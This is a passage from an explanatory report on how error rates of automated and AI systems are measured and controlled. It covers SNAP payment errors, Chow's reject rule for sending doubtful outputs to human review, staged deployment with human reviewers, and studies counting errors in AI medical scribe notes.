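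Congress may instead delay the shift of SNAP costs to states. Henderson (2026), in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, reports that the chairs of the two agriculture committees released a bill on 6 December that would give states two more years. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes a delay, arguing that states with high error rates would keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

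### Could AI get states below 6%?

Some of these errors are mistakes that software could spot, such as a wage that a caseworker typed incorrectly from a payslip. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated what would happen if states used AI to help find errors before paying benefits. The simulation used real SNAP cases from the 2024 fiscal year in which state reviewers had already found the errors. It compared three ways to direct an experienced member of staff:

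- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and the reviewer searches the riskiest ones.
- **AI flags.** A language model reads every file and points to specific discrepancies, which the reviewer checks.
- **Both.** The reviewer checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches cases without flags.

In the simulation, 26 states and the District of Columbia started with error rates of 6% or more. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of these 27 below 6%, while risk scores alone did so in 25 and AI flags alone in 19. Where the combination and risk scores alone both worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Review generally cost far less than the smallest penalty a state would face.

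Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right, but no language model read any files for the study. AI could not detect most errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Depending on which kinds of error Chohlas-Wood assumed AI could detect, its flags alone brought the error rate below 6% in 14 to 27 places.

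Much of the cost advantage follows from other assumptions. The study assumes that a reviewer checks a flag in five minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors, or almost eight an hour. Searching one part of a file without a flag is assumed to take ten minutes and succeed half the time, so at most three searches an hour succeed, even if every file contains an error. That may be too pessimistic about unaided reviewers, since staff in one state checked two kinds of income in under five minutes per case. When Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, the combination still cost less in most places. The study makes a good case for a trial, but a state shouldn't budget on the sevenfold saving until someone has measured how well AI finds errors in real files.

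The simulation also shows why a tolerated error rate is useful. A state with a target of 6% can work out which method reaches it and what it would cost, but none of the methods would reach a target of zero.

### Who bears the errors

The average error rate can be low even when one group of people gets most of the errors. Suppose the benefits office misreads the income on 0.5% of its million applications, or 5,000 households, and 4,000 of those errors fall on the 50,000 applicants with handwritten payslips. Their error rate is 8%, while everyone else's is about 0.1%. A random sample of 300 applications would include only about 15 with handwritten payslips and would probably pass.

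An office that tolerates some errors can address this by sampling the groups separately. In a sample of 300 applications with handwritten payslips, it should expect 24 errors, and the batch would almost certainly fail. The office can then send all handwritten payslips to staff and let the software read the rest. This works only for groups that someone has thought to sample, and it requires checking a separate sample for each group.

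SNAP's error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that gives its poorest families too little can have the same rate as one that gives them too much. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, complains that the debate has focused on what states will pay and neglected the low-income households that the errors affect most.

A single system can also repeat one mistake across many cases. If a clerk mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay, the error affects that clerk's cases, and a colleague may notice. Software that misreads one employer's payslips this way may do so for every worker there on the same day. The problem is older than AI, and SNAP reviewers already have separate codes for programming errors and for errors in computer-generated mass changes.

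Defenders of the system reply, correctly, that a repeated mistake is easier to fix once someone has found it. Engineers can correct the software and search the records for every case with the same pattern, while a hundred clerks' separate mistakes have to be found one at a time. But random sampling can miss a rare pattern for a long time. If a fault affects 100 households in a million, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. Complaints from the households may well reveal the fault sooner.

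### When volume outgrows accuracy

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes an agency whose workload grows faster than its accuracy improves. If AI helps people produce three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, for example from 5,000 (0.5% of one million) to 7,500 (0.25% of three million). To keep the number from rising, the agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of its original level.

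Human review may not make up the difference, because the reviewers have more to read as well. If V is the number of applications, p the error rate and d the reviewers' catch rate, the number of errors that get through is

V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors at first, so 1,000 of the 5,000 get through. If the extra work makes them hurry and they catch only half, 3,750 of the 7,500 get through, even though the software has become twice as accurate. Hiring more reviewers helps for a while, but Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, an agency that has just enough reviewers and doubles their number will be short again after 2.6 years.

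Naito's paper is theoretical and its growth rates are assumptions, but sudden surges do happen. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

Naito limits the argument to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A benefits office is partly protected from a flood of applications, because there are only so many households and each needs one application at a time. And if the extra applications come from eligible families who had found the old form too difficult, the office makes 2,500 more errors but perhaps two million more families get food. More weak patent applications would also add errors, but with much less benefit.

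An organisation that cares about the total harm can limit the number of errors as well as the rate. If the benefits office will accept at most 5,000 wrong incomes a year, its tolerated rate is 0.5% for a million applications and about 0.17% for three million. When the software can't meet the lower rate, the office has to accept fewer applications or pay people to check more of them. arXiv, where researchers post preprints, chose to limit its intake in 2026 and now allows each person two submissions a month. A food aid office can't reasonably make hungry families wait until next month, so it would need more people to check the software's work.

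## The case for sending doubtful cases to human review

A benefits office that can't turn applicants away has to decide which outputs its staff should check. Supporters of reviewing only the doubtful cases point out that errors are not spread evenly. Software rarely misreads a clear printed payslip from a large employer, but it may misread most of a creased handwritten one. If the office can tell which documents the software is likely to misread, it can automate most of the work and still have people check most of the errors.

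Suppose it costs $4 to review a field, and a wrong field that nobody catches costs $400 in later corrections and harm to the household. The office reads 40 million fields a year and gets 200,000 wrong. Accepting everything would cost $80 million in errors, and reviewing everything would cost $160 million in labour. Now suppose the software can pick out a doubtful 10% of fields that contain 164,000 of the errors. Reviewing only those fields costs $16 million, and the 36,000 errors among the rest cost $14.4 million, for a total of $30.4 million. Even if reviewers catch only half of the errors they see, the total is $63.2 million, still the cheapest option.

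If the errors were spread evenly, any 10% of the fields would contain only 20,000 of them. The office would then spend $16 million on review to prevent at most $8 million of harm. The case for selective review therefore depends on finding the doubtful fields.

### Chow's rule

In the 1950s, banks wanted machines that could read numbers printed on cheques in magnetic ink. Worn print and electrical noise could make one character look like another. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, worked out when such a machine should reject a character. It would do so if even the most likely reading was too uncertain, and a person could then inspect the character. Chow's two papers on the subject, from 1957 and 1970, appear in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

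The rule compares two costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, r the cost of reviewing it and e the cost of an error that nobody catches. Accepting the output costs p × e on average. Reviewing it costs r, if the reviewer always finds the right answer. Review is therefore cheaper when

p > r/e

A review costs $4 and an error costs $400, so the office should review any field that has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the system's confidence scores are accurate probabilities, that means reviewing every field that scores below 0.99.

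The cut-off depends on how much harm an error does. If a misspelt street name costs $10, review isn't worthwhile until the chance of error reaches 40%. If a wrong income costs $4,000, the cut-off is 0.1%. Chow similarly noted that, on a cheque, reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. A clerk would probably notice an asterisk in the middle of an amount, but a nine looks as plausible as a four.

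Real reviewers miss some errors. Let d be their catch rate, the share of the errors put before them that they correct. A reviewed output then still costs p × (1 − d) × e on average in missed errors, on top of the cost of the review. Review is worthwhile when

p × e > r + p × (1 − d) × e

which simplifies to

p > r/(d × e)

If reviewers catch half of the errors, the office's cut-off rises from 1% to 2%. Worse reviewers should get fewer cases because each review prevents less harm for the same $4. If reviewers caught only 1% of errors, the cut-off would reach 100% and no review would be worth its cost.

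Lonkar gives another version, in which every reviewed field has the same chance of being wrong afterwards, however doubtful it was before. The cut-off is then that chance plus r/e. If 0.5% of fields are wrong after review, the office should review fields with more than a 1.5% chance of error. This version suits reviewers who retype the value from the document, while a catch rate suits those who check the software's answer. It also allows for review that makes things worse, since a field with a 0.2% chance of error is more likely to be wrong after someone retypes it than before.

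The office also needs to know how many cases it will have to review. The share of outputs sent to review can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the cut-off. Every reviewed output has at least the cut-off's chance of being wrong, so a larger share would contain more errors than the system makes. Hellman and Raviv (1970) prove this limit for a choice between two answers in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, and the same reasoning works for any number of answers. With an overall error rate of 0.5%, a cut-off of 1% sends at most half of the fields to staff, and a cut-off of 2% sends at most a quarter.

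This assumes the estimated chances of error are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are significantly wrong. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. For example, if a system estimates a 0.5% chance of error for handwritten payslips when the true figure is 5%, the office will accept them all under a 1% cut-off. A separate threshold for handwriting could correct for that.

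### A cheque reader in American banks

By the 1990s, banks were using machines that rejected cheques they could not read confidently. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun and colleagues, 1998) describes one that read the amount written in numerals. It first had to find the amount, which on a business cheque is easy to confuse with a date or a cheque number. It then compared its best reading with the alternatives to estimate the probability that it was correct, and rejected the cheque if that probability was too low.

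The bank had decided in advance that, to be worth buying, such a machine had to read half of the cheques with less than 1% wrong, leaving the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the 83% of cheques it accepted, was about 1.2%.

An earlier system had read 68% of the same cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%. On a million cheques, the new system would send 170,000 to people instead of 310,000, but both systems would let through about 10,000 wrong amounts. A bank that cared more about errors could have raised the threshold for accepting a reading until reviewers had as much work as before, and fewer wrong amounts would have got through.

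One per cent of 646 cheques is only six or seven, so the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. The system was still useful enough that the equipment maker NCR built it into its cheque readers. American banks began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

### What sends an output to a person

Low confidence is only one review trigger. Offices often combine several, because each misses different errors.

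| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A cheque reader rejects an amount that scores below the threshold | Wrong answers with high scores |
| Failed validation rule | The balance on a bank statement doesn't follow from the previous one | Wrong values that satisfy the rule |
| High value | Staff check every invoice above $10,000 | A $12,500 invoice that the software reads as $1,250 |
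| Disagreement between runs | Two readings of a payslip give $1,350 and $1,850 | Mistakes that both runs make |
| Unfamiliar document | An employer switches to a new payslip design | Errors on familiar documents |
| Random selection | Staff check one accepted field in every 100 | About 99% of the errors |
| Legal category | A clinician must decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary | Wrong approvals |

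*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the most common confidence score, the probability the model assigns to its top answer. This score requires no extra work from staff, but it doesn't flag errors the model makes with high confidence.

Validation rules, like the check that an invoice's items add up to its total, can catch some of those. But a failed check can also mean that the document itself contains a mistake, as Lonkar notes, so the reviewer shouldn't change the numbers just to make them add up.

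A rule that sends high-value invoices to review relies on the amount the software has read, so an invoice may skip review if the software misreads its amount as smaller. A field's importance depends on how it is used as well as on the size of the number in it. Lonkar points out that a date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline.

Two runs of the same model on the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so comparing them catches fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors and an error rate of 0.5% each, both runs would be wrong on only one field in 40,000. Comparing different pieces of evidence helps. For example, a cheque normally states its amount in both numerals and words, so a system can read both and reject the cheque if they differ.

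Unfamiliar documents need a different kind of test. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. A smudged digit that could be a three or an eight is ambiguous, even if the model was trained on thousands of similar payslips. A redesigned form is novel, and the model may be inaccurate on it because the training data contained nothing like it. A separate program can compare each document with the training data and stop unusual ones before the model processes them. An office can add this filter to any model, but it will let through a smudged digit on a familiar form because it does not use the model's output.

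If staff check a randomly selected 1% of the 36 million accepted fields, they will see only about 360 of the 36,000 errors. But this audit sample gives a good estimate of how many errors got through. Because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where errors are likely, it can also turn up kinds of error that the other triggers for review aren't designed to catch.

Sometimes the law requires a person to decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing requests for care, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The rule applies no matter how confident the software is. It protects patients from automated refusals, but it wouldn't stop a mistaken approval. It may also fail to prevent a wrong refusal if the clinician relies on an AI summary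 that leaves out an important test result.

### Choosing a threshold

As the threshold rises, people have to do more and more work to find each additional error. Chow gives an example in which a machine tells two equally common characters apart using one noisy measurement. The average measurements for the two characters are some distance apart, and the table uses Chow's formulas for a distance of four standard deviations:

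| Review if the chance of error exceeds | Coverage | Selective risk | Extra reviews per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 2.3% | |
| 10% | 93% | 0.58% | 4 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.10% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.016% | 270 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, showing an office what error rate to expect in the unreviewed cases for a given amount of review. In this example, reviewing 7% of the characters removes about three quarters of the errors. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.1% doubles the number of reviews but removes very few more errors.

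The selective risk is much lower than the cut-off because the cut-off applies to the most doubtful output that the machine accepts, and most accepted outputs are safer. Chow proved that selective risk cannot exceed the cut-off if the estimated probabilities are right. The table also shows why the benefits office should stop at 1%. At that point, finding one more error takes 100 reviews at $4 each, and the $400 total equals the cost of the error.

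For real documents there is no formula for the curve, so the office has to plot it from a calibration set. For each possible threshold, staff count how many outputs in the set the system would accept and how many of those are wrong. Suppose the set has 10,000 fields and the tolerated rate is 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts 9,000 fields, of which nine are wrong. That is exactly 0.1%, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be 0.17%.

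Lonkar therefore requires the upper end of the plausible range to meet the limit. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.98 the system accepts 6,000 fields and gets one wrong. The upper end is then about 0.08%, which is low enough, but the office has to review 40% of its fields instead of 10%. A larger calibration set would narrow the range and might allow a lower threshold.

An office that tries many thresholds may pick one that did well partly by luck. Lonkar therefore proposes testing the chosen threshold once on fresh documents, and not relaxing it if the result is disappointing. Selective risk can also go up as the threshold rises, for example if the software gives its highest scores to a type of form that it consistently misreads. Even a carefully chosen threshold may not keep the error rate within the target once the documents change.

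The confidence score also has to apply to whatever the office is accepting. An application with 40 high-scoring fields can still have a fair chance of containing an error, so an office shouldn't accept whole applications based on their field scores.

### When there are too few reviewers

Chow's rule assumes that the office has a reviewer for every case that justifies one. If the rule selects four million fields for review but the staff have time for only two million, the obvious choice is to start with the fields most likely to be wrong.

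Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that sending reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong can waste their time. For example, a payslip might be so blurred that the software has a 60% chance of misreading it, but a reviewer has only a 10% chance of making out the right figure. Reviewing it has a 6% chance of fixing an error. Another payslip is legible and has a 20% chance of error, which a reviewer would fix 95% of the time. Reviewing that one has a 19% chance of fixing an error, so it is about three times as useful.

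Park and colleagues rank outputs by

chance of error × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review

This is closely related to the rule for imperfect reviewers. Review is worthwhile when p × d × e/r is greater than one, and a short-staffed office should start where that number is highest. The difference is that ease of repair varies from one error to the next, whereas d is an average across all errors.

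They tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made the other half wrong, for example by changing a number or overstating what the evidence covered. When people could review 144 answers, ranking by the chance of error alone selected about 142 wrong ones, and the new ranking selected 144. But a fixed rule could use the evidence to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by the first ranking, compared with about 102 of those selected by the new one.

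The new ranking did worse on serious errors. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by impact, the new ranking left 67% of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 55% for the simpler queue. In one breakdown, it sent none of the answers that overstated the evidence to review, because these were hard to repair. An office using it might fix many wrong numbers but leave more harmful claims in circulation.

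The result also depends on what reviewers can do. Park and colleagues counted an error as dealt with only if a fixed rule could correct it, but a caseworker who can't read a payslip could phone the household or hold the payment. The study had no human reviewers, and the researchers chose the weights for repair and impact themselves. When they raised the weights behind ease of repair by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The general argument is sound. But before relying on such a ranking, an office would need to record which errors its own staff fix.

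### Reducing review in stages

An organisation with a new system doesn't yet know where the errors are, so it can't safely choose which outputs to leave unreviewed. Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for prisons and for probation and parole agencies, therefore reviews everything at first. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz introduces a tool that transcribes officers' meetings with the people they supervise and picks out the important information.

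| Phase | Officers testing the tool | What Recidiviz's reviewers read | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Everything, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | Everything, while an AI evaluator runs in parallel | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10 | 10%, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
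| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, while the AI evaluator checks everything | None |

Reviewers grade each output by the harm it could do. A BAD output, such as a note that someone uses drugs when they said they don't, could lead to the wrong official response. A PARTIAL output has significant mistakes, such as giving a task to the wrong person, that cause trouble but don't risk a wrong official response. A GOOD output has only the small distortions one would expect from a human notetaker.

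The tool moves to the next phase only if the rates of BAD and PARTIAL outputs are both below set limits, which become stricter with each phase. A sustained spike in errors sends it back to the previous phase, even after full release. Inagaki doesn't give the limits or the measured error rates, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is.

Recidiviz also uses the human reviews from the early phases to train and check the AI evaluator. After full release, people still read every output that the evaluator flags as BAD or PARTIAL, along with a sample of those it rates GOOD. The sample matters because the evaluator may miss kinds of error it was not trained to detect.

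The riskiest step is probably the move to phase 3, when people stop reading every output. At 200 meetings a week, reviewing 10% means reading 20 outputs. If the evaluator flags 16, reviewers have room for only four of the 184 it didn't flag. If 1% of those 184 are BAD, reviewers would find one about every 25 weeks, while about two a week would go unnoticed.

Going back a phase also becomes harder as more people rely on the tool. In phase 2, returning to closer supervision affects at most five officers. After full release, going back to phase 3 would restore the limit of 200 meetings a week, and agencies in several states might have to write their own notes again.

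## What counts as an error and who does the counting

Recidiviz moves its transcription tool to the next phase only if few enough outputs are graded BAD or PARTIAL, so a stricter grader could keep the same tool in testing for longer. Every error rate depends on who counts the errors and what they count as an error. The effect is small for a printed payslip, because anyone can compare the recorded income with the figure on the page. But the office still has to decide whether "monthly income" means pay before or after tax, and whether a missing accent in a name is an error. Testers who decide these questions differently will report different error rates for the same software.

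Drafted text leaves far more room for disagreement about what counts as an error. Much of the evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the doctor to check and sign.

### A census of three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and counted the errors in the resulting 565 notes. One product wrote two notes per consultation. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and 40 were written by the researchers. In 30 of those 40, the researchers planted details that scribes tend to get wrong.

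AI models did nearly all of the counting. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, checking for one kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every remaining candidate, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

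The 618 findings include duplicates, because two passes could pick up the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that they amount to about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates don't affect the 31.3%, since a note counts once however many errors it has. The five largest groups were:

| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the note records an aspirin allergy |
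| Invented name or sex | 93 | The note calls a patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, but the note gives only the advice that followed |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Invented examinations | 42 | The note of a telephone call includes a physical examination |

On one telephone call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. A specialist who reads that note later will think someone looked at the rash. Two of the three products wrote up examinations that hadn't happened, in ten consultations altogether.

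Some of the other errors may be due more to the test than to the products. The scribes had no patient records, whereas a hospital's system would often supply the patient's name and sex. A scribe in a real clinic also has the appointment date, so it could reasonably work out what "yesterday" meant. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates from the error count, 24.8% of notes still had an error.

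Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. One, a doctor who co-wrote the study, confirmed 20 of 21 upheld findings. The other, who had no part in the study, confirmed 12 of 12. This is good evidence that most of the 618 are real. But the clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors, so the panel may have thrown out many genuine mistakes. The clinicians may also have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

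The authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if hospitals worry about how to measure errors. They have published their prompts and all 618 findings, so anyone can run the same count on another product. But they haven't named the three products or released the notes, so nobody else can reproduce these figures. They also had no notes written by doctors for comparison, so the census can't show whether the scribes make more mistakes than doctors do.

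### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on their own method. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a different instruction. The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate if it could defend doing so at all. The lenient one told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for something minor. (The lenient instruction is lenient about evidence of error, so it makes the scribes look worse.)

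| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Either 28% or 97% of the same notes contain an error, depending on the instruction. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Fox and colleagues don't treat any of these figures as the true rate.

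The lenient review upheld every error that the panel had upheld and 889 more, many of which are matters of judgement. For example, when the candidate error was text under the wrong heading, the panel upheld 4.3% of cases and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is worth moving, but a model looking for a reason to excuse it can nearly always find one.

The standard can also change which product looks better. The strict panel upheld 4.5 times as large a share of candidates for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and the second and third products swapped places.

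The number of omissions depends especially on the rules for counting. In earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their census. One reason is that their panel excused an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. When they rechecked 40 rejected omissions, 10 had been rejected for this reason. If a scribe leaves the allergy list blank but mentions a penicillin allergy in a paragraph about the patient's childhood, the panel would not count an omission, but a doctor who reads only the allergy list may prescribe penicillin. AI judges also tend to miss omissions, which could lower the count further.

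### Two rates from one vendor

Companies that sell AI scribes have run into the same problem. Fox and colleagues describe a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), all of whom worked for the company whose scribe they tested. It covered 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI's notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The company could honestly quote either number. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged things that weren't errors, and a buyer can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

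People also disagree about whether a reasonable inference counts as an error. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) reports that evaluators marked several statements in one doctor-written note as incorrect because the patient hadn't said them. The lead clinician reviewed the note and found nothing wrong with it, since the doctor had inferred those conditions from what the patient did say. In a second vendor study that Fox and colleagues cite, counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the flagged rate on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

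It seems fair to allow a scribe fewer inferences than a doctor. The doctor saw the patient and may have good grounds for a conclusion that nobody voiced, but the scribe has only the recording.

### One sentence in 68 and one note in three

Some published rates are much lower because they use a smaller unit, such as the sentence. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors read each note and marked any sentence that the transcript didn't support, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination.

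Those sentences came from 450 notes, so the average note had about 29. If hallucinations were independent, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 35%

As with the fields on an application, clustering could put the true share much lower or somewhat higher, in this case anywhere from about 1.6% to 42%. A company could therefore advertise an error rate of 1.47% while a critic says that a third of its notes are wrong, and both could be right about the same notes. (The similarity to the 31.3% in the scribe census is a coincidence. Fox and colleagues tested other products and also counted omissions.)

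The more useful unit depends on the question. A doctor deciding whether to read each note before signing it needs to know how many notes contain an error. But a strict reader will find an error in nearly every long note, so the rate per note can't separate good notes from bad. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), AI judges flagged at least one hallucination in 86% of notes and at least one omission in 97%. A company comparing two versions of its scribe would learn more from the rate per sentence.

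Omissions are hard to express as a rate, because a missing sentence isn't one of the sentences in the note. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omissions, nearly four per note. They divided these by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which gives a rate of 3.45%. This denominator makes the rate look small, because much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note.

The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, most of which tried a different prompt or way of working. One experiment produced 25 serious hallucinations in 25 notes and another produced only one. A hospital would use a single version of the scribe, and the average is a poor guide to that version's error rate. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, and they ran the experiments to find the version with the fewest errors.

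### How serious is a serious error?

Many companies report a separate rate for the worst errors, but someone has to judge which errors belong in it. Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

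Fox and colleagues used a similar definition for "critical" errors and found that 77% of their graded findings met it. Their process had already removed most of the minor errors, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all scribe errors are critical. The two clinicians who graded severity also differed. The doctor among the authors rated four of 20 errors as more serious than the written guidelines implied and none as less serious, while the independent clinician tended to rate errors lower.

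### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which led to an investigation by the state of Texas. On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company over allegations that its accuracy claims were false and misleading (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, press release, 2024).

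Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* reports that the investigation found the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have misled hospitals about the products' safety. The state alleged that the advertising broke its law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented what the company had signed. No court ruled on the dispute, so the true rate remains unknown.

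The slogan alone is hard to test because it doesn't define "severe" or give a unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, hospitals should expect at most about 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per sentence and each summary had 30 sentences, they should expect up to about 1,600. Even with a clear unit, someone would have to check roughly 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support the claim.

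For comparison, Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations at a rate of about 650 per 100,000 sentences. Pieces could still be right, because it used different software for a different task and may have meant something much narrower by "severe". A company can make almost any error rate very low by counting only the worst errors.

The Assurance of Voluntary Compliance that Pieces signed runs for five years. Whenever Pieces advertises a measure of how well its generative AI performs, it must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor back up its claims. It must also tell customers what its products are for, what kinds of data and models it used to build them, what limitations it knows of, including risks to patients, and what kinds of misuse make errors more likely.

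The assurance doesn't require any particular level of accuracy. Pieces could still advertise a rate of 1 per 100,000, but hospitals would now be able to see how it arrived at the number.

### Legal duties to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will place a similar duty on many more companies. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state what accuracy users can expect and which foreseeable circumstances could change it.

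These duties have gaps. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a standard way to count errors, so one provider could report errors per field and another errors per document. It also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Software that only copies wages from payslips into a database might therefore be exempt, although the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

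The duty was due to apply from August 2026 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment has moved the start date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is now August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time and left the Act's heavy demands on high-risk systems in place.

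Fox and colleagues note that NHS England's guidance tells any organisation adopting an AI scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and to keep auditing the scribe's notes afterwards. But a workshop run by Britain's medicines regulator recorded that there were no established standards for measuring these products. An English hospital could therefore receive a rate of 6% from one supplier and 24% from another, even if the second supplier's scribe is better.

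### A claim that someone else can check

To be useful, a claim about an error rate has to state the unit, the severity of the errors included, who reviewed the output, what standard they applied, which documents or cases they covered, when, and which version of the system they tested. The scribe census provides all but the last:

| What to state | The scribe census |
|---|---|
| Unit | Notes with at least one upheld error |
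| Severity class | Errors that Claude Opus 5 rated as medium or high importance |
| Reviewer | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Standard | Reject a candidate error if there is any defensible reason to |
| Population | 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations in English, from British general practice and American outpatient clinics |
| Period | Notes produced in June and August 2026 |
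| Model version | Unknown, because the researchers had no version numbers for the products |

Without a version number, nobody can tell whether the scribes on sale today are the ones that Fox and colleagues tested.

A benefits office could state all seven in two sentences: "From March to May 2027, version 4.2 of our software recorded the wrong monthly income, which we class as a critical error, for 0.4% of printed payslips. Two caseworkers independently read a random sample of 5,000 payslips without seeing the software's answers, and we counted any difference of $1 or more in pay before tax as an error." Another office could repeat that count on its own payslips and compare results. It would also know that the 0.4% doesn't apply to handwritten payslips or to version 4.3.

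## Whether a low error rate can be demonstrated and sustained

An office that states its unit, its standard and its software version has made a claim others can check, but it also needs enough evidence to support that claim. Suppose staff compare 299 randomly chosen fields with the original documents and find no errors. The true error rate is probably not zero, so the office needs to know how high it could be.

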